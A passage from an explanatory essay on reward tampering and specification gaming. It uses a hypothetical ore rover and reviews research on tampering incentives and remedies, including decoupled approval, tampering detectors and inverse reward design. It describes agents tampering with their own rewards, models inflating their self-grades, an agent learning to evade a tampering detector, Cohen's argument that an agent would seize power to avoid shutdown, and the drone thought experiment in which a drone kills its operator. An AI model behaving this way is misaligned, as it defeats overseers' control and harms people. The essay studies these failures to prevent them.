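The cost of testing depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that the rover earns 0.6 per step and that trying to tamper costs it one step of normal work. If the attempt works, it earns 1 on that step and every later one. If it fails, the rover earns nothing on that step and goes back to 0.6. With m steps to go and a probability P of success, the attempt pays if

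P·m + (1 − P)(m − 1)·0.6 > 0.6·m,

which simplifies to P > 0.6 / (0.4m + 0.6). A rover that cares about one step needs a 60 percent chance of success. With five steps it needs 23 percent, and with a thousand, 0.15 percent. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents much less dangerous, though they are also less useful for long projects.

The argument predicts a catastrophe, rather than just a faulty machine, only with its last two assumptions, which are the hardest to test. The interviewers ask why an agent clever enough to seize power wouldn't just change a number in its own memory instead. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch the agent off, so over a long horizon the small hack is worthwhile only if the agent can also stop people from interfering. He expects a less capable agent to hold back for the same reason.

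That answer assumes that someone is watching and that the agent can foresee being switched off. Neither was true in the tomato grid. Only the first four assumptions are needed for a weaker conclusion, that the agent will tamper whenever it can do so with little effort and no consequences. Even that should trouble a company that wants ore.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The argument assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward. Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to it, and that the agent need not value reward itself.

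His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise trash and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never reinforced any thought of pressing it. If the robot's aim is tidying by then, it would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and make the robot tidy less in future.

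Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. This weakens the case for expecting deliberate tampering, but the agent may still learn a goal its designers didn't intend. By the same reasoning, the ore rover might learn to seek a certain metal, or high readings as such.

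Cohen instead replies that an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another can't rely on a fixed aim. It has to learn what counts as success in each game from some observation, such as the score, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. In his view, "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. The reply is strong for a general-purpose agent but weaker for a rover that does one job.

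The type of algorithm matters too. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is a program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner agrees about AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, but considers it irrelevant to real systems. *Two notions of a goal* also distinguishes agents whose training ends before they are put to use from agents that keep learning, which reward can still reshape.

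The tomato grid shows that an agent can learn to tamper without caring much about reward. A2C, one of the two algorithms that learned to use the bucket, is a policy-gradient method of the kind Turner discusses. Turner concedes that an agent that hits its reward button while exploring will hit it more often. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. Designers can do this with a button but not with a rover's detector, which is always within the rover's reach.

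### Tampering that doesn't pay

The theoretical arguments predict that agents will tamper because tampering earns the most reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found agents that tampered even though they could have earned more reward by doing the task.

In one task the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned reward for relieving three artificial "needs": seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's discomfort D was the sum of the three squares, and it earned the amount by which D fell at each step. As with a vacuum cleaner that pays for every gram it dumps, the intermediate terms cancel, so total relief over an episode is

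D₀ − D_T ≤ D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that used it and ignored the task could earn no more than 0.75 in total. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. Yet PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

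These agents' policies stayed close to random, so they hadn't discovered a clever plan. Choosing randomly among seven actions resets the needs about once every seven steps. The needs then hardly build up, so picking up the key brings almost no relief, which may be why the agents lost their guidance towards the goal. Losing guidance isn't the whole explanation, because in one comparison agents with no needs at all solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs solved it in 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run. This small penalty was enough because tampering gained the agents little, whereas the bucket or a delusion box offers more reward for as long as the agent uses it.

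Researchers have also asked whether language models that learn to exploit flawed tasks go on to tamper with their rewards. Metoyer's review of earlier work describes a study in which this happened, though very rarely. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward. Training rewarded this tampering directly, so the experiment is weaker evidence that other kinds of gaming lead to tampering.

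The same paper argues that tampering needs a different remedy from other reward hacking. A better-written reward can fix a badly specified task, but it doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the reward. In that case, designers have to change what the agent maximises or how it receives information about success.

### Goals defined over the world

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends having the agent maximise a utility function defined over its model of the world instead of its observations. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Such a rover would predict that smearing dust on its detector would raise the readings without changing the ore in the rocks, so it would assign the plan no extra value. It would reject the delusion box for the same reason, because the box could only make it worse at finding ore.

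This seems right for an agent that already has such a goal and a sound model, and it shows that intelligence alone doesn't lead to tampering. The proposal requires an accurate model, but its defenders reply that an agent with a bad model will suffer simpler disasters anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

Getting the goal into the agent is a harder problem. Someone has to identify what counts as ore within a model that the agent learned from sensor data. If the agent learns this from examples, the examples also reach it through sensors. Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn a written instruction into a program that selects actions as we intend, though he doesn't think it impossible. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem only because its goal doesn't involve ore.

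### A site that always reports the maximum

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a mathematical form that covers tampering, faulty sensors and misspecified rewards alike. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In an honest state it changes nothing. In their example of a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the function for the shower turns any true reward into the maximum.

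Suppose the ore rover can settle at any of three sites. The true reward per step is 0.2 at A, 0.8 at B and 0 at C, but dust at C makes the instrument read 1. A rover that maximises observed reward settles at C and gets 0.8 less true reward per step than it would at B.

A rover that tries to maximise true reward, and treats the readings only as evidence, can make the same choice. Suppose it knows that at most one site is corrupt. It gives equal weight to no corruption and to corruption at each of the three sites, so each site has a ¼ chance of being corrupt. It has no reason to expect a corrupt reading to be high rather than low. If a corrupt site is worth 0.5 on average, the rover estimates that C is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.875 and B is worth ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.725. More visits to C don't correct the estimate, because they repeat the same false reading.

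Everitt and colleagues proved a general version. An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its world. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. So without some assumption about the corruption, no learning method can do much good.

The solution is to let the agent learn about a site while it is elsewhere. Suppose that at each site the rover can get a report on all three, perhaps from a colleague who has assayed samples, and that only the site where the rover receives the report can corrupt that report.

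| Where the rover receives the report | Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Site B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Site C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reports from A and B agree that C is worthless. They could be wrong only if both sites were corrupt, and the rover knows that at most one is, so it settles at B. If at most q sites are corrupt, reports from more than 2q places are always enough to find the truth, because most of them will be correct. A report from a single place that is certainly not corrupt, such as the company's laboratory, is also enough.

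An ordinary reinforcement learner observes only the diagonal of this table (0.2, 0.8 and 1), so it can't make the comparison. In a small simulated grid with one corrupt tile, a Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. Agents that chose at random among the high-reward tiles did far better. A later section covers this approach.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the solution works only if the corruption comes from the place where the agent gets the report. If the rock at C is a look-alike that the people who assay it also mistake for the real thing, all three reports will be favorable and the majority will be wrong.

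### Scoring one action while taking another

Decoupled approval applies a similar idea to training. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with a supervisor who scores actions by how desirable they are overall, including their later consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected score at each step without planning ahead. At each step, the policy makes two independent choices of action. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training uses the score to adjust the probability of the scored action, not the one the agent took.

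Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers with its score the other half. The supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes back. If the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, tampering returns 10 and working returns 1, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled choices, the agent chooses the action to be scored independently of the action it takes. It is then tampering half the time whichever action is scored, which adds an average of 5 to either score. Working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so working keeps its advantage of 1.

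For policy-gradient training, let a be the action taken, k the action scored, δ(k) its honest score and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ln π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ln π(k)] + E[c]·E[∇ln π(k)],

where ∇ln π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The last term separates in this way because c depends on a and not on k, and it equals zero because the probabilities of all actions must always add up to 1. Tampering therefore drops out of the average update.

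The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every action's score. If tampering instead made the channel return 10 for "tamper" and 0 for "work", the averages would be 5 and 0.5, and training would reinforce tampering. The supervisor must also be able to judge long-term consequences, which may be the hardest part of supervision.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collected apples. The simulator stored its feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

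| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
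| Reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without long-term planning, which gave the agent no reason to go looking for the blocks. It still threw a block when it came across one on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed much of this remaining behavior. The 6 percent in the last row presumably comes from accidental collisions, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

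The results are averages of two training runs, and the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling works when the supervisor is reliable, but it does not show how well decoupling would work with a person who sometimes misjudges an action.

The detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

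### Detecting tampering from what a model has learned

A detector might do better if it drew on the tampering model's knowledge. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets to test this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). In one, short programs act on a "vault" that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes a diamond. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for instance by leaving a hard rock in its place and rewriting the other two checks.

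The detector learns from trusted examples, whose measurements are known to be right, and from a larger untrusted set, which includes some unlabeled false positives. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. To predict a successful deception, the model may have to represent both that the diamond is gone and that the checks will pass. The aim is to extract the information that the diamond is gone from the model's internal activity.

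One method uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault passes the hardness check but fails the others, something has probably interfered. A simple classifier learns to recognise the model's internal activity in such cases, then flags similar activity when all three checks pass. An ore rover could use a similar method by also weighing each rock, since dust on the detector window would raise the X-ray count without making the rock denser.

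Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a real diamond above a false positive. On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how well they compared with a classifier trained on the true answers. According to its main text, none came close, but according to its summary table, all four did. Looking for inconsistent measurements worked best on a set of stories about a company's AI system that may deceive its auditors, but it was still far from perfect. On a fourth set, where the task was to tell correct code from code that merely passed its tests, no method beat the baselines. In one example from that set, a function meant to add two numbers instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

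The approach needs a trusted set in which people can rule out tampering, and the method based on disagreement also needs failed attempts that resemble the successful ones. Two of the four sets contained no strong evidence of failed tampering. The examples were fixed in advance, so no agent could adapt to the detector. If designers used such a detector to set an agent's reward, training could reward the agent for tampering in ways the detector misses, as it did with the blocks.

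## Cases from real machines, and two doubtful stories

Nearly all the gaming described so far took place in simulators, though policies that had learned to open the wrong drawer also did so on a physical arm. Three more systems provide evidence from outside simulation: a circuit from an experiment in artificial evolution, a laboratory where robots make materials, and AEGIS, the program that picks rocks for NASA's Mars rovers. None looks for gas leaks or searches underwater, so they are a poor guide to how robots behave in those jobs.

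| Machine | Goal | Proxy | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | Generate a steady 25 kHz signal | Strength and frequency of the output over 2 milliseconds | A genetic algorithm that selects among designs |
| A-Lab | Make new inorganic materials | A program's reading of an X-ray pattern | A program that tries recipes until one succeeds |
| AEGIS | Measure the rocks that scientists want | Brightness, size and shape in a photograph | A fixed ranking rule |

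### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, from ten transistors. Ordinary oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and Layzell wanted to do without one. A genetic algorithm generated designs, and a computer set up each one as a real circuit on a board of programmable switches and scored its output. The algorithm then recombined the better designs to make the next generation.

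Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Let a be the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k a constant. The score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

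for frequencies above 60 Hz, and a alone for anything lower. The ratio rewards a constant frequency, and the last factor is largest at the target of 25 kHz. The 60 Hz limit excluded hum from the 50 Hz mains supply, so Layzell had already foreseen one outside signal that could earn points.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, which came within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell think these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, so a stray signal had to stay steady only that long to score well.

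The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When someone brought a hand close to many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This confirms that the circuits had the very sensitive input a radio needs, but it doesn't show that radio waves produced their scores. Bird and Layzell write only that it "seems" so. Switching off the computers and scoring the circuits again would be a more direct test.

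If the explanation is right, this is specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition. The circuits scored well without generating the signal, and the measuring equipment wasn't at fault, because a signal was present at the output. The score is also hackable in Skalse's sense if the designers prefer a poor oscillator to none, because a steady stray signal at 25 kHz earns the whole frequency bonus, five times what a true oscillator at 5 kHz earns. The case doesn't meet Laidlaw's definition if the base policy is a random circuit, because a random circuit doesn't oscillate either, so the radio is no worse.

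Some of the true oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope, because current was flowing to earth through it. These circuits had come to depend on other equipment in the room, but they hadn't gamed the score, because they did what the designers wanted while the computer was scoring them.

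Bird and Layzell point out that a simulator contains only the physical effects its programmers thought relevant. A simulated circuit board would have had no radio waves to pick up, so testing in simulation would not have revealed this loophole. Habitat had the opposite problem, since its simulator let virtual robots slide along walls in a way real robots couldn't.

### A-Lab and the question of what is new

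*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product. The pattern has peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, which helps identify the substance.

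Machine-learning models match the peaks to known and predicted crystals. A second program then estimates how much of each substance is present by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target makes up more than half of the product, A-Lab stops working on it. Otherwise it tries other recipes until one succeeds or none are left.

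Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the 41 compounds and two more that the team had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. In seven, the target made up less than half of the product even by A-Lab's own analysis. They found at least one error in 35 of the other 36, and several in many of them.

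| Error | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordered structure, although chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Fit based on a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correct identification of a compound that chemists had already reported | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. For example, the database that supplied A-Lab's targets predicted that Mg₃NiO₄ would have magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regular positions. But in a well-known family of compounds, the two metals occupy the same positions at random. The ordered version would produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks them.

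For some targets, X-rays can hardly distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one. The predicted pattern for an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony is almost identical to that of a disordered one that chemists reported in the 1980s. The laboratory would need another kind of measurement to tell them apart, because a better program for reading the peaks would not help.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, had answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he published more data supporting the results and accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist outside the dispute, called the approach very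 interesting but thought a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 successes out of 57 targets. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

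These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues criticised, and the two teams were partly answering different questions. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, a compound can be both a success for A-Lab and a substance that chemists already knew. The corrected article therefore supports the claim that A-Lab can usually make its targets, but no longer supports the claim that it discovered dozens of materials. The teams still disagree about the quality of some fits. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included, while Leeman and colleagues consider known substances a better explanation in many cases.

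A-Lab fits the loose definition of specification gaming in one respect, because it met the stated criterion without delivering the novelty that the original article claimed. But most of the gap between the criterion and that novelty existed before the robots mixed any powder. People had chosen targets missing from a standard database of known crystals, and the source of the predictions lists no disordered compounds, so the targets included many ordered versions of familiar substances. The recipe search contributed little, since 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds came from initial recipes that a program had based on similar materials in the literature, without feedback from earlier X-ray results on the same target.

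The stopping rule could still favour errors, as it does for a household robot that stops at the first object it takes for a sofa. A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six each. If each failed recipe had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, six failed recipes would produce at least one false success 26 percent of the time. This would be a small-scale winner's curse, and it could happen even if A-Lab learned nothing about its X-ray program.

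The mistake about disorder has happened again. Microsoft presented a compound as a proof of concept for MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new materials. Chemists had made the compound in a disordered form, and Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) that this form was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

### AEGIS and the bright rocks

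AEGIS has worked well for a decade, even though a rock's appearance is a much cruder proxy than an X-ray pattern. According to NASA JPL, which developed it, AEGIS chose the material that the scientists preferred more than 93 percent of the time in its first year of regular use on Curiosity. The expected figure for "blind" pointing, in which the rover aims without having seen its surroundings, was about 24 percent. Over roughly the first four years, the figures were more than 86 percent for AEGIS and less than 20 percent for blind pointing.

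The figures for blind pointing are estimates of what would have happened, not results from a trial that alternated the two methods. The first-year sample is also small. *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*, a Space.com article, reports that the rover used AEGIS 54 times in almost eleven months. But no plausible error in these figures would close a gap of nearly 70 percentage points.

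A run in July 2016 shows why appearance was a good enough guide. Curiosity had just driven 13 metres, and the team wanted to measure outcrop, solid rock that is still where it formed. As NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* explains, the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose, so the team set AEGIS to prefer bright ones. Less than half an hour after the rover took its photograph, the laser had fired at nine points on a suitable rock.

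Brightness is less reliable on Perseverance, where the usual settings also favour pale outcrop. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that if there is no outcrop and the loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, AEGIS sometimes selects a patch of pale soil between them. This happens more often where the soil looks rough, perhaps because the program finds more edges there to join into an outline. In a few other cases it selected nothing. After one drive ended on a slope with the camera facing west and the sun in the picture, AEGIS rejected the few targets it found because it couldn't estimate their distance reliably. Francis and colleagues describe the soil measurements as a small minority but don't give a count.

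None of this is gaming, because AEGIS doesn't learn from its scores, so they can't lead it to choose pale soil more often. Its errors also do little harm. The laser measurement that follows usually shows what the target was made of, and scientists sometimes want to measure soil.

AEGIS also adds to human choices instead of replacing them. During an 83-day drive, Perseverance measured 112 targets with its laser, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS. Curiosity averaged 255 laser shots per Martian day before AEGIS came into use and 311 after. JPL calls this a 25 percent increase, but its figures give 22 percent. More shots don't necessarily mean more knowledge, but one of the extra targets had the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured, and the scientists followed up on it.

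The ore company could copy much of this arrangement. Its rover could use a fixed rule to choose which rocks to measure, and people who see the measurements could decide whether to dig. The arrangement is less useful if the final measurement has the same weakness as the rule, as A-Lab's X-ray patterns did for the lead oxide.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

In a much older story, a standard warning in machine learning courses, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts the photographs perfectly, including some held back for testing, but fails on new ones. The researchers realise that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

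The story may not be true. The writer Gwern collected many versions and could not trace them to a documented experiment. The versions differ in the country, the decade and even the cue, which is sometimes the time of day or the quality of the film. Without an original study, nobody can check how accurate the network was or how the researchers established what it had learned, so the story is not evidence that this failure happened, let alone that it is common.

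The tank story is still a correct illustration of how a test can mislead. Suppose the researchers keep back 100 photographs from the same two sets. A network that detects only clouds labels all 100 correctly. On 100 new photographs, half of them with tanks and with weather unrelated to the tanks, it gets about 50 right. Testing on kept-back photographs can reveal that a network has memorised individual pictures, but not that it relies on a cue that runs through the whole collection.

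Even if the story were true, it would be closer to goal misgeneralisation than to specification gaming. The goal was to detect tanks, the proxy was accuracy on the labelled photographs, and the optimiser was the training algorithm. Every label was correct, and the network's score would have fallen as soon as the weather changed. Shah and colleagues documented the same kind of failure in an agent that learned to follow an expert instead of learning the order of the spheres.

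### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone lost points when a human operator ordered it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the orders.

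News outlets around the world reported this as a real Air Force test. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. There was no drone, simulator or training run, so the story is not evidence of what any machine has done. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

As a thought experiment, the story describes a real incentive. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, but one that kills its operator can attack all ten sites and earn 100. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator lowers that score to 50, so obeying is better than killing the operator, but destroying the tower still earns 100. Like the penalties in Osei's cleaning grid, this one covers only an exploit the designers have already thought of.

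The drone's incentive depends on what it may do when it receives no orders, a detail most retellings leave out. If it may attack unless someone forbids it, cutting the link lets it attack freely. But if it needs approval for each attack and earns points only for approved ones, it can't earn any points without the link, so it has a reason to protect both the tower and the operator.

Even with the first rule, a drone would behave this way only if its software found that the operator's orders lowered its score. A planning program could calculate this from a detailed enough model of the situation, while a trained policy would probably have to hit the operator or the tower by chance during training and then score higher. Either way, the programmers would first have to build a simulator in which the drone could fire on its own side and destroying the tower stopped the orders.

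## Treating the written objective as evidence of the goal

In the drone story, each penalty covered only an exploit that somebody had already thought of. To allow for unforeseen problems, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* an agent that treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the true reward, but only in the environments they had in mind. In other environments it stays uncertain about what they want, so it can avoid unfamiliar situations or ask about them.

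### What a written reward reveals

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer wants it to hurry and to keep off the grass, and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well on a training map. The map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may then drive straight through lava on another map.

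The reward for a path is w · φ, where φ lists features of the path, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and w lists their weights. The designer wants w* but writes a proxy w̃. The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good true outcomes in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average of φ over the paths that the robot takes on the training map when it follows w̃. The number β stands for the designer's skill. At zero they pick a proxy at random, and at high values they nearly always pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate w is the true one:

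P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, so the fraction compares the chosen proxy with its alternatives.

### A training map without lava

In a small example of what the robot can learn, each step subtracts 1 point, and the training map has a six-step route to the target over dirt and a four-step route with three steps on grass. The true weight is either 0 or −2 for each grass square and either 0 or −10 for each lava square, and all four combinations are equally likely beforehand. The designer could write any of the four and writes −2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the six-step route.

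If the designer really minds the grass, the long route is worth −6 and the short one −10. If not, they are worth −6 and −4. Two of the four possible proxies lead to each route, so with β = 1 the probability that the designer would write this proxy is

- e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.49 if grass matters
- e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.06 if it doesn't.

The robot can therefore be 89 percent sure that grass matters. No route on the map touches lava, so the weight on lava appears in neither line, and the probability that lava is dangerous stays at 50 percent even though the designer set the weight to 0.

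The numerator is the same in both lines, since the robot never drives on grass. Everything the robot learns about grass comes from the denominator, Z(w), so it can't leave that out. To compute Z(w), it has to work out how it would behave under every possible proxy, which takes four plans here and infinitely many if the weights can take any value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried approximating Z(w) with a random sample of proxies. They also tried summing over possible paths instead, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the robot's training behaviour β times.

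### Planning for the worst case

On a new map, the short route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour over dirt takes 12.

| Weight the robot uses for lava | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as the designer wrote | −4 | −12 | Short route |
| −5, the average of the two possibilities | −9 | −12 | Short route |
| −10, the worst case | −14 | −12 | Detour |

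A robot that is uncertain about the weights can still enter the lava if it maximises expected reward, because it plans with the average weight and ignores how widely the possible weights differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples sets of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case reward. They got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking it once for the whole path. With the per-step method, one sampled set of weights that makes lava dangerous is enough to keep the robot away, whatever that set implies about other terrain.

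Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same features to every option doesn't change which one a robot picks if it maximises expected reward, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If the robot measures every option against its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Measuring against the average features of its training paths worked best in these tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old one.

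*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the robot learns from an expert's demonstration instead of a written reward. The demonstration leaves the robot uncertain about the value of one tile. Planning with the average reward, the robot values crossing the tile at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the robot goes around. By its own estimate, it gives up 2.8 points on average by doing so.

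### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They compared robots that took the proxy literally with robots that combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning, and recorded the share of runs in which each kind entered lava.

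In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The cautious robots reliably avoided the lava. The paper shows the results in a chart but doesn't print the percentages.

In the second version, two sensors reported the terrain. They always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Suppose the true reward for a square is w₁ if only sensor 1 reports the target, w₂ if only sensor 2 does, and w₁ + w₂ if both do. Training shows only that w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is true of many pairs of weights.

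| Possible weights (w₁, w₂) | Both sensors report the target | Only sensor 2 reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot whose proxy relies on sensor 2 scores the two kinds of square equally and goes to the nearer one. The risk-averse robot compares worst cases of 1 and 0 and goes where the sensors agree. The same rule could have helped with PIXL's false copper peaks if the software had kept the two detectors' readings separate. The rule doesn't protect against a look-alike that fools both sensors equally.

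A harder version removed the terrain indicators. Each square produced 50 numbers, with a different distribution for each terrain, and there was no separate detector for lava. When the designer's proxy was a linear formula fitted to the raw numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava. Readings from three kinds of terrain leave most combinations of 50 weights undetermined, so many formulas that fit the training map equally well penalise lava. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and it sometimes labelled lava as "target".

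These tests favour caution because the unfamiliar terrain was always dangerous. The team also counted only runs in which the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

### What caution costs a search

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. This is a serious problem for a searching agent. If a new kind of rock is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10 to the ore company, it is worth 10 on average, but a rover that plans for the worst case will drive past it.

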